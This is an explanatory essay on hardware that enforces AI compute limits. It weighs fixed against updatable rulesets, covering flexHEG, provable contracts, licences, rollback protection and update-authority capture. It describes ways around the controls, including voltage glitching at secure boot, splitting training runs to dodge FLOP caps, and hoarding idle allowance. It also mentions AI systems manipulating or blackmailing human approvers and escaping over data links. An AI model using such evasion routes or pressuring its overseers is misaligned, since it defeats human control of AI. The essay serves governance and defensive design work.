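# Fixed or Updatable Safety Rules in Hardware That Enforces AI Limits

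## What is enforcement hardware, and how are its rules fixed or changed?

Enforcement hardware is a device with a protected component that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a set of rules. The device could be a chip that trains AI models, a drone, or a machine that synthesises DNA. The protected component holds a *specification*, a formal statement of what the device may and may not allow. It also holds a *checker*, a small program or circuit that tests whether a proof, a signature or a measurement meets the specification. AI safety researchers propose such devices for cases where ordinary controls seem weak, such as when a state can ignore penalties or an AI system has gained control of the software around it.

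Before the device leaves the factory, somebody has to decide whether its rules can change later. If the rules are permanent, nobody can seize the power to change them, but any mistake in them lasts as long as the device does. Changeable rules let mistakes be fixed, but they give power over every device to the *update authority*, the person or group whose approval makes a device accept new rules. Theft, pressure, bribery, collusion or a political takeover could put that authority in the wrong hands, which is called *capture*. Much of the disagreement over enforcement hardware is about whether designers should fear capture more than mistakes in the rules.

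### Two proposals

A finished mathematical proof can be checked quickly and mechanically, even if it was very hard to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on this difference. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python that can verify proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. A simple machine can therefore enforce limits on a far more capable one. An untrusted AI system may write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, but it may not write the checker. The program and proof together are called *proof-carrying code*, and the hardware runs the program only if the proof passes.

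A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. The idea extends the smart contract, a program that a blockchain executes exactly as written, from payments to physical machines. A GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models, would run only proof-carrying code, and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety. Because the hardware would block violations, compliance would not depend on the threat of legal action.

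Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these contracts to be updatable because they expected conditions to change. They therefore added the *provable meta-contract*, which is secure hardware that controls how people create and update other contracts. Their main example is a voting procedure for updating a contract, though the paper, which they call a manifesto, gives it only one line. A meta-contract could also require every contract to obey local law, and at the highest level it might encode basic human values. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro has since presented provable contracts as a replacement for liability law.

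The second proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG), is closer to engineering. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who goes by "davidad", originated the idea, and an early public memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, described it in August 2024. The fullest account is a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller computer, the *guarantee processor*. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions going in or out.

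Suppose the rule caps the computing work used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each guarantee processor counts the FLOP behind every intermediate result and sends the count in a signed receipt when the result moves to another chip. The processor blocks any operation that would push the training run over the cap. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and can also blow many microscopic fuses, which leaves the chip useless. This tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

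The two proposals differ in what is checked. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof about the code, while a flexHEG mostly uses measurements and signatures. Petrie and colleagues doubt that a chip could check every relevant rule by itself. Malicious intent, for example, is not a technical property of a computation, and many safety properties of advanced AI systems cannot yet be defined precisely enough to test automatically. Petrie and colleagues also treat enforcement as optional. The same hardware could let an owner prove claims to others, such as "this model used less than so much FLOP", without blocking anything. If it does enforce rules, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set them.

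### What exactly can change

"Updatable" covers several decisions that a designer can take separately. Take a chip that stops any training run at 10^26 FLOP, a figure that Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the series, use as an illustration. Four parts of that chip could each be permanent or changeable:

- the specification, which lays down what counts as a training run, how to count FLOP and what the chip must block;
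- the numerical settings, here the figure 10^26;
- the checker, meaning the code or circuit that does the counting and comparing;
- the rule for accepting updates, meaning whose signatures the chip requires and how many.

The specification in the form that a device currently enforces, numbers included, is its *ruleset*.

Separating the numbers from the rest is useful because numbers go out of date fastest. The compute used to train the largest AI systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms. If that rate held for the five years a chip might stay in service, a cap equal to the largest training run on the day of sale would end up at about a thousandth of the largest run. Changing a number within a known range is also less dangerous than replacing the logic. Petrie and Aarne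 suggest that a smaller majority could approve a new setting within a specified range, while a whole-system update would need a supermajority.

The rule for accepting updates matters more than the other three parts because whoever can change it can then change everything else. The checker poses a different problem, since the old checker may be the only thing available to check its replacement.

### How a rule becomes permanent

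Chip designers have two standard ways to make information permanent. In *mask ROM* (read-only memory), the bits are part of the circuit pattern that the factory prints onto the silicon. Every chip from the same mask carries the same bits, and changing them means making new chips. The other way is to use fuses, each of which stores a bit that can flip only once. An ordinary fuse is a tiny link that a strong current destroys, while an *antifuse* starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor under high voltage. Fuses are set after fabrication, so each chip can receive different values, such as a unique identity key.

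The choice between mask ROM and antifuses affects security. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered through it, each of which controls some essential logic and can halt it. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Every block needs a public key to recognise genuine permissions. Petrie puts that key in mask ROM because a key written into antifuses after manufacture could be the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. Since the key is public, an attacker who scans the chip learns no secret.

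Petrie also advises using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key does not unlock them all. This is in some tension with the first piece of advice, because a key in mask ROM is the same in every chip made from that mask, and giving a new batch its own key means changing the mask.

Antifuses are good for counting because a counter made of them can only go up. In one variant of Petrie's design, each block burns one bit for every permission it uses, and 2,000 bits would be enough for daily permissions over five years. But burning a bit requires a high voltage from outside the block, so an attacker who can disable that supply may be able to stop the count.

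None of this is absolutely permanent, because a laboratory with a focused ion beam can cut and redraw circuits. But the features on the most advanced chips are too small for most common focused ion beam tools to resolve, and Petrie's attacker would have to make thousands of these edits on every chip. In practice, "permanent" means that nobody can change the rule remotely or cheaply in bulk.

### One update, step by step

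To lower a device's cap from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, for example, the update authority would replace version 7 of its ruleset with version 8. The update follows the same process that phones and laptops already use for *firmware*, the low-level software that runs a device's components. Petrie and Aarne provide pseudocode for the signature check.

1. The authority's engineers produce the new firmware file and compute its *hash*, a fingerprint of 256 bits. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
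2. The authority signs the hash with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one.
3. The file and the signature reach the device by any route at all. The device computes the hash for itself and tests the signature against it. If the authority has several members, the device ignores strangers and duplicates and counts the valid signatures until it reaches the required number.
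4. The device compares the version number of the file with a value in secure memory and rejects the file unless its number is higher.
5. The device stores the file and restarts. A procedure known as *secure boot* checks the signature again before any of the new code runs. Once version 8 works, the device raises the stored value to 7, and version 7 will no longer run.

The version check in step 4 is called *rollback protection*. The signature on version 7 stays mathematically valid forever, so without the counter, an owner who preferred the old cap could keep a copy of version 7 and reinstall it later, and the device would accept it. An owner could also reinstall an old version with a known security hole.

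A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file, but not that the new rules are correct or that the signer is the key's rightful holder. A thief who has the key can sign an update that no device can distinguish from a real one, so designers care a lot about how many people hold the key.

Someone with physical access to the device can also attack the check. Petrie and Aarne report that the most common method is to replace the firmware with an altered version, then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment when secure boot tests the signature. On an unprotected chip, this can let the altered firmware pass the test. Designers can defend against this by repeating the important steps, in series or in parallel, and looking for inconsistent results.

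### Why the device has to need permission

So far the owner has installed version 8 willingly, and for some purposes voluntary updates are enough. A device can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of what it is running, including the version. If the only aim is to let others verify claims, they can decline to trust a device that still reports version 7.

Optional updates do not work for rules that must bind everyone. An owner who wants to train a model above the new cap will not install the update, and version 7 will continue to permit the run. Sending a shutdown order does not help either because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and can block any "stop" signal. The solution is to reverse the default so that the chip stops when it receives no signal, an arrangement engineers call a dead man's switch.

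In Petrie's design, for example, each security block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number it uses only once, and the owner sends the nonce to whoever issues permissions. The issuer returns a *licence*, a signature over that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each authorised operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. The nonce prevents the owner from copying and reusing a licence.

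Petrie and Aarne add a minimum version number to the licence so that the authority can force an update. When the authority wants every chip on version 8, it issues only licences that require version 8 or higher. A chip still on version 7 keeps running until its current licence expires, then stays idle until its owner installs the update.

No part of this requires an internet connection. A courier can carry the update file, the nonces and the licences on a storage device. Some operators will also want a *data diode*, a link that physically restricts data to one direction, so that permissions can come in but no secrets (and no AI system) can get out. Petrie's random nonce is a problem with such a link because it has to leave the chip. A secure clock on the chip, combined with dated licences, avoids this problem. Petrie's variant, in which the nonce is the block's identity number plus a count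 of past licences, might also avoid it, since an issuer who knew both could work out the next nonce without receiving data from the chip.

The device also needs a way to detect when a licence has run out. A secure clock does this directly. The device could instead count processor cycles, but an operator could then secretly leave the chip idle and save up its allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

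An owner can ignore an update until the current licence expires. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a device might have to update. In a talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggested a target of perhaps every ten minutes, about 13,000 times as often, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency. A courier could hardly deliver updates that often, so chips at isolated sites would need a continuous broadcast through a data diode. Short licences also make any interruption in delivery more disruptive. Petrie advises making them last long enough, for example days, for operators to restore a broken connection by other means.

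Forced updates let whoever issues the licences disable every chip without changing any rules, unless the designers include a *baseline ruleset*, a minimum of permitted computation that remains available after a licence expires. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the private keys, every chip that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

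### The part that never changes

In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change how the device accepts later updates, including who may sign them. Dalrymple also asks for a quorum that can change the quorum itself, so that a system could begin under one government's control and pass to many without new hardware.

When a device powers on, the first code to run has to check whatever runs next. If that code were in rewritable memory, anyone able to write to the memory could remove the check. Designers therefore put it in read-only memory, together with a key or the fingerprint of a key. This is the *fixed root*, the part of a device that nobody can change after manufacture and that decides which updates the device accepts. The Nvidia H100 already has one. Ansari describes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, followed by a secure boot that verifies signed firmware. Tegmark and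 Omohundro's contracts raise the same problem. A meta-contract governs the contracts below it, and a higher meta-contract may govern that one, but nothing controls changes to the topmost, so it is either permanent or open to change by anyone who can get at the hardware.

A designer who wants updates has to choose how much to put in the root. If the root contains only a signature test and some keys, the update authority can replace every rule on the device. Outsiders can't install updates, but nothing restrains the authority itself. A larger root also contains limits on what an update may do, and these limits apply to the authority too. If the whole ruleset is in the root, there is no update authority.

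The people behind flexHEG have not agreed on how large the root should be. Dalrymple originally planned a ruleset that would restrict future rulesets. For example, no later update could force owners to report to the authorities. An update could also give up certain powers irreversibly. In a report two months after Dalrymple's talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this most likely infeasible for early versions. It would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions in that language of terms like "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that enforces them and that nobody can ever correct. The language would have to be rich enough for rules no one has thought of yet but simple enough to reason about. They also cautioned that people with the power to set rules may not choose to limit that power. They concluded that a verification-only device, without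 any forced updates, would probably serve the spirit of the original plan best.

That objection is strongest against broad limits such as "no backdoors" and much weaker against narrow ones. The root can keep a setting between a minimum and a maximum by storing two numbers and comparing the setting with them, without interpreting any language. The infeasibility judgement therefore rules out only the larger roots that would have to interpret what an update means.

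Even the smallest root can become insecure, because it contains a particular signature algorithm. If a quantum computer or a mathematical advance breaks that algorithm, an attacker can forge updates. Ansari, drawing on an industry body for secure computing, notes that retiring a cryptographic method built into hardware requires replacing the hardware. Petrie and Aarne therefore want quantum-resistant signatures from the start, and Petrie would mix blocks with different algorithms in one chip so that breaking one algorithm does not defeat every block.

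### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete enforcement device of either kind in public, but several of the parts are on the market. The closest existing technology is the *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor that protects data and code from the rest of the machine. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI computing, lists Nvidia's H100, H200, GB100 and GB200 among the AI chips that now have one. Signed firmware, fused keys and attestation are therefore ordinary commercial technology. In these products they protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre, which requires trusting the chip vendor, but they don't limit what the customer computes.

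Licences that unlock hardware also exist. Intel On Demand switches on processor features for a fee, and Ansari compares it with a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a current licence falls back to 1% of its performance. A state that wants to train a forbidden model has much more reason to attack such a lock than a paying Intel customer does.

The parts specific to enforcement are much less developed. In April 2026, Ansari rated them on a scale where "requires R&D" means plausible but without a working prototype, and "speculative" means a concept with no clear route to a product.

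| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Chip location from signal delays, in software | near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | requires R&D |
| flexHEG-based verification | requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | speculative |

Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed, so the ratings may lean pessimistic. Petrie and Aarne do mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail but is still some way from enforcing limits. Petrie's off-switch is a circuit design that no one has reported building. Ma and Forzani at Princeton, in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), cut an AI chip's performance by up to 80% by restricting its internal memory, but only in a simulator. They agree with Ansari that most enforcement mechanisms are still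 policy proposals that nobody could build as they stand.

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI data centres, notes that such features must be in the chip design before *tapeout*, when the design goes to the factory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. A transition that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 is now out of reach for built-in hardware. In the meantime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees.

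Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card that connects each chip to the others, and they outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The first step is to develop, within one to three years, an enclosure that reveals tampering, which is enough to detect cheating after it happens. Holding an owner to a rule in future also requires the enclosure to disable the chip when someone breaks in, which they give a lower priority.

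Proposed legislation in the United States is more modest. The Chip Security Act is a response to smuggling, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A June amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the government a year to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can verify whether someone has diverted them illegally. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the definition is loose enough for periodic inspections to count, and the chip itself might not have to change. When Rehman was writing, on 18 November, Congress was still negotiating the measure as part of the annual defence bill and expected a final text in December.

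The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association told lawmakers in March that it was potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, saying in private that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The technical evidence favours Foster's account. Engineers have already shown that they can check an H100's location by signal delay without changing the hardware, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

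The Chip Security Act would not require enforcement hardware. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch, a geofence or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. If the bill passes in that form, exporters will have to help show where a chip is, but the chip will still run whatever its owner loads onto it.

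## What is gained when nobody can change the rules?

The main argument for permanent rules is that an update authority is dangerous no matter who starts out in charge of it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever can update a device can weaken its rules, tighten them, aim them at a particular owner or switch the device off.
2. Attackers and governments will want that power.
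3. No safeguard can keep it from them with certainty.
4. So the surest protection is never to create the power.

This is the argument from capture. It is fairly strong, though it proves less than its supporters may hope.

### What an update authority could do to a fleet of chips

Petrie and colleagues, who want updatable devices, concede that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use them. The power is cheap because one signed file can bind every chip, without inspectors or courts. The third part of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, goes through the possible abuses in most detail. It mostly imagines an agreement in which several states act as approvers, the members of a shared update authority. Between them, the two reports describe these abuses:

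- A group of states with enough votes passes a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. The motive could be a political quarrel, or a wish to force a leading AI state to share its technology.
- A government that issues a separate licence for each device refuses one to a particular user.
- An approver refuses to sign any new ruleset, so that every device stops when the current one expires. This would be worst if the approver had already found a way to free its own chips, because it would then disable only everyone else's.
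- A state that has secretly found a way around the rules vetoes all changes to them. Its rivals stay bound by limits that it no longer obeys.
- All approvers agree on a stricter ruleset, but a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres. The chips there cannot tell that a newer ruleset exists.
- The operator of the servers that chips contact to prove their location changes which places count as allowed. If the operator can tell the chips apart, it can shut one down by not answering it.

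More simply, someone who captured the whole authority could also sign a ruleset that permits everything and install it only on their own chips. That might be the worst case for a device meant to prevent dangerous AI training.

These abuses are serious, but the risk of them depends on the design. Petrie and colleagues point out that a device that only verifies claims gives states no coercive power they did not already have. If owners can decline updates, the authority can offer new rules but not impose them. A ruleset that applies to everyone also makes it harder to single out a victim, although a rule against one type of chip could apply to everyone on paper and still affect only one country.

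Some of the abuses don't require changing the rules. A chip with its whole ruleset in read-only memory can still be shut off remotely if it needs a new licence every three months or a response from a location server before it will run. To rule out remote shutdown completely, a designer would have to give up licences and outside location checks as well as updates. That would also remove a safeguard. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that hides chips from inspectors by claiming to have lost them. If those chips need licences, others can at least confirm that nobody is renewing the licences.

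### Who would want this power

Omohundro argues against making people approve what powerful AI systems do, because the approvers would become targets. An AI system could manipulate them directly or use blackmail, bribery or coercion. He proposes that people define the rules in advance and machines do the checking. His worry applies even more to people who hold an update key, because one signature from them affects every device and there may be only a few of them to find. Thieves have stolen signing keys in other industries, and governments have given orders to keyholders.

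Aarne and Petrie give a partial answer for governments. They argue that states would build such a system only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that those states would seek some form of control anyway. The United States already restricts and monitors chip exports. A government without an update key would use inspections, export bans and seizures instead.

This answer doesn't apply to thieves or hostile AI systems, because fixed rules leave no key for them to steal. Even for governments, the fallback methods are slower and easier to see than signing a rule change. A state that wanted to disable a rival's data centres would have to act in a way that the rival would notice in advance or could at least trace afterwards.

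### How well anyone can guard it

Dalrymple is optimistic about the part of the guarding that depends on software. He cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks. If he is right about software, engineers could prove that a device accepts only updates with genuine signatures, but not that the people who signed them were honest or that nobody was threatening them.

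Sharing the power among several approvers helps with this, but it also creates new opportunities for abuse. Suppose three states share the power to extend an expiring ruleset. If one signature is enough, any state can secretly extend the old rules for itself. If all three must sign, any state can threaten to refuse and let every chip lock down. If two must sign, any two can do either to the third.

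Commercial hardware also falls well short of the standard Dalrymple describes. In February 2025 AMD, which makes many of the processors in data centres, disclosed a flaw in how its chips check updates to their *microcode*. Microcode is a processor's lowest layer of instructions, and the manufacturer can patch it after sale. The chip should load only patches that AMD has signed, but the flaw let someone with administrator rights on the machine load malicious microcode and break the protection around a customer's data. Google researchers reported the flaw, which affected six series of AMD's EPYC server processors.

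The need for administrator rights is little reassurance because, as heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* explains, this kind of protection exists to keep administrators out. On enforcement hardware, the administrator would usually be the owner, whom the rules are meant to bind. An update path therefore gives a way in to people who have no signing key, as well as to those who steal one. A chip that could not load new microcode would not have been open to this attack.

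The same case also counts against permanent rules. AMD located the faulty check in the processor's read-only memory, where a designer would put a fixed root, and corrected the problem with a microcode update. Customers can use attestation to confirm that a machine has the fix. In May, AMD (2026) announced fixes for further flaws affecting the security processor in its server chips. Without an update path, AMD would have had to replace the chips or leave them vulnerable.

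Owners may not know how much an update authority can do. Ledger sells devices that hold the secret keys to people's cryptocurrency. In May 2023 it announced an optional recovery service, for which new firmware would let a device encrypt the owner's secret, split it into three fragments and send them to three companies. Many customers had thought the secret could never leave the device, and in 2022 Ledger had said that a firmware update could not extract it. During the dispute that followed, Ledger acknowledged that it had always been possible to write such firmware and that customers had to trust the company not to. It postponed the launch and promised to publish more of its code.

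Ledger's customers were upset to learn of a power that had existed since they bought their devices, even though nobody had taken control of the company and the service was voluntary. An owner of an updatable AI chip would be in the same position, because they could tell little from the chip's current behavior about what a future signed update could make it do.

The premises of the argument from capture therefore hold up well for devices with forced updates or licences. Giving nobody the power to change the rules is the surest protection against capture, but it also means that nobody can repair the device. To show that permanent rules are better overall, their supporters would also have to show that capture is a larger risk than being unable to make repairs.

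### Promises that nobody can take back

Even if nobody steals a key, permanent rules also make *credible commitments* possible, meaning promises that others can rely on because the person who made them can no longer break them. This is why Dalrymple wanted updates to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly, though he and his colleagues later judged this most likely infeasible for early devices.

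An irreversible commitment removes some rulesets from the set that a device could ever be made to accept, and no later update can add them back. A fully permanent ruleset is the extreme case, where only one remains.

One use of fixed rules is sharing AI models between countries. A country that uses a foreign model over the internet depends on a supplier who can gain leverage by threatening to cut off access. Dalrymple suggests that the country could instead run the model on its own protected hardware, which would prevent the supplier from withdrawing access and the country from retraining the model for other purposes. These protections would offer little assurance if a later update could remove them.

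Another use is in treaties. A powerful state can usually leave an ordinary treaty whenever it wants. Aarne and Petrie note that leaving would be harder if chips enforced rules that no state could rewrite alone. The state would have to start making unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. Weaker states could therefore put more trust in stronger states' promises about AI.

The trouble is that such a commitment also binds the victims of cheating. Aarne and Petrie show this with a simple model of two rivals. Each gets a value of 1 if both keep to the agreement. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins a race that avoids one, then keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as

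*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

When *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. That threshold falls to 56% when *W* is 2.

If an agreement relies on verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so *q* stays fairly close to one half. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to remove the limits on its own chips would be racing against a rival whose chips are still limited, which raises *q* and makes cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable, as long as verification is enough to address the danger.

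Permanent rules would make this problem worse because the victims could not vote to release their own chips, as they might be able to under updatable rules if the cheat had no veto. The model is crude, and Aarne and Petrie admit that it counts defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which probably understates the temptation to cheat. Whatever the exact numbers, though, an unbreakable promise is valuable only if the device actually enforces it on everyone.

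Petrie and colleagues describe a milder option, *binding commitments*, in which an owner locks a device to a ruleset for a set period and cannot unlock it early. Others can verify that the lock is in place. Two rivals could each lock their devices on condition that the other does the same. They could renew the locks some time before they expire, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. They could also start with a small share of their chips and take turns adding more. Temporary locks would provide much of the credibility of a permanent rule, but a mistake in the ruleset would last only until the lock expired.

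### The program that nobody could switch off

The best-documented case of people deliberately destroying their own power to make updates is Tornado Cash, a *mixer* that pools deposits from many cryptocurrency users so that observers cannot easily match a deposit to a withdrawal. Its developers uploaded it to the Ethereum blockchain in 2019 as smart contracts, and at first they could change the contracts that held the pools. In 2020 they permanently removed this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This left at least 20 contracts that nobody could alter or delete.

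In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in their favour. Judge Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. TREA* that the law allowed the government to block foreign "property", which has to be something a person can own. Owning something includes being able to keep others away from it, and nobody could do that with Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine's owner can unplug it.

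The case shows that unchangeable contracts can withstand a determined government. The Treasury could forbid people to use the contracts, but it could not order anyone to change them, because nobody could. They kept running throughout, and Willett noted that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

One of the six users had donated to Ukraine anonymously for fear that Russian hackers would target him. The contracts protected him and the North Koreans equally well, and the developers could not have excluded the North Koreans even if they had wanted to. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law has downsides, but he held that fixing this was up to Congress. For AI hardware, the equivalent would be a loophole in a permanent ruleset, which would stay open to anyone who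 found it.

The protection did not extend to the people behind the contracts. By the time of the ruling, Dutch authorities had arrested one developer and American prosecutors had indicted two others. The court's reasoning also leaves changeable contracts exposed, because somebody controls them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making a contract upgradable may bring it back within reach of sanctions. It also describes legislation that requires some blockchain organisations to use contracts that can be amended, so developers can face pressure both to allow changes and to prevent them.

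The legal shield would probably not extend to AI chips. A chip is property, whatever rules it contains, so a government could still seize it or ban its sale. The practical lesson still applies, because no court or ministry can force anyone to change rules that nobody is able to change.

### Where the control goes instead

Once the update key is destroyed, some control over what AI chips may do passes to the companies and states that make the next generation of chips. Some stays with whoever supplies the information the rules depend on, and a great deal belongs to whoever wrote the specification.

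An analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, suggests that older chips drop out of the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. A permanent ruleset therefore governs that work only until newer chips take over, after which the rules in the newer chips matter more. Anyone who could capture an update authority might instead try to capture the chip designers to influence those rules.

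But this would be a much slower way to take control. An authority that makes devices update every three months can change the rules for a whole fleet in that time. Replacing the fleet takes roughly 11 to 16 times as long, not counting the years needed to design the new chip. Replacement also involves factories, sales and deliveries that other states can watch. Aarne and Petrie add that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way. Controlling new chips therefore still gives an authority power over the rules, but that power is harder to use suddenly, secretly or alone.

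Rules that depend on outside information pose a harder problem, because whoever supplies the information can regain the quick and selective power that permanent rules were meant to remove. If a permanent rule allows a chip to run only in certain countries, the chip has to measure its distance from trusted servers, and whoever runs the servers can abuse them in the way described earlier. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips contact the servers anonymously and trusting servers from several states, but they admit that an operator could respond by ignoring every chip that doesn't identify itself. Dalrymple instead proposes that satellites broadcast signed signals, which a chip could receive without sending anything back. The satellite operator could not pick out a single chip by its replies, but could still stop broadcasting or send false signals.

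Even a simple cap on training has this problem. A developer could get around a cap of 10^26 FLOP by stopping at the limit, taking out the partly trained model and feeding it back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a statement that it is genuine. But then the auditor can hold up a developer's work by refusing to sign.

The other suggestion gives nobody that kind of discretion. The chip would accept data only if a fingerprint of it had been on a public blockchain for, say, three months. A developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP in steps would need at least 30 months. The rule would still depend on the blockchain and an accurate clock, but neither requires anyone to judge a particular developer. Designers who want permanent rules should therefore prefer rules that need little outside information and rely on information that nobody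 can easily withhold from one owner.

Whoever writes the original specification has the most lasting influence. If the rules are permanent, someone who gains control of the drafting process never needs to control anything else. Omohundro suggests that organisations such as NIST, the American standards agency, could write provable security contracts for many users to share. This would save a lot of work, but it would also make the drafting committee a very attractive target.

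This worry has some precedent in the long-standing speculation, mentioned by Aarne and Petrie, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot such a weakness. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states which distrust each other develop the design together and justify every choice. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. The second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

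Fixed rules are at least drafted in a limited period, before any device exists, and everyone affected can examine the text before agreeing to it. An update authority needs protection for as long as its devices are in use. But these safeguards work best against hidden flaws. Comparing two processors won't reveal that a specification is unfair, because if both implement it faithfully, their outputs will always match.

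## What goes wrong when the rules cannot be corrected?

A device with permanent rules keeps every mistake its designers made, and rules that were right at first can become mistakes later. Five kinds of error matter for enforcement hardware:

- The specification leaves something out or gets something wrong.
- The checker accepts a false proof.
- Somebody breaks the cryptography that the device relies on.
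- The world changes, so that a limit such as a compute cap no longer tracks danger.
- The people who live under the rules come to reject the values in them.

More careful work before manufacture can reduce errors in the specification, the checker and the cryptography. It helps much less with changes in the world or in people's values, because nobody can test for those in advance. Owners have good reason to report errors that make a device too strict, but errors that make it too lax could go unreported for years, because an owner who finds a loophole has a reason to keep quiet.

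### Mistakes in the specification

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during a search of more than eight months in three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs across several servers and keeps their data consistent.

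| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could void the guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| *Shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | A user could slip extra commands into a request |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

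Finding no protocol bugs is a success for formal verification, since even mature systems without proofs have many. The bugs were in components at the systems' edges, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code, while the full systems had 20,000 to 54,000. In these components, the developers had made assumptions about the network, the disk and the users, and some were false. For example, Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but sent updates by a method that can lose messages. One lost message could stop a server's users from ever seeing an update.

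The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. The count also leaves out any bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, because Fonseca and colleagues did not look there. Hardware flaws can undermine a proof's guarantees. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle (2026) recalled on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in 2018. The processors behaved in ways that everyone's models of them had excluded.

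A guarantee processor would have the same kind of limits. Its designers might prove that it adds up FLOP correctly, but the proof would assume that the data available to the processor reflects all of the chip's work.

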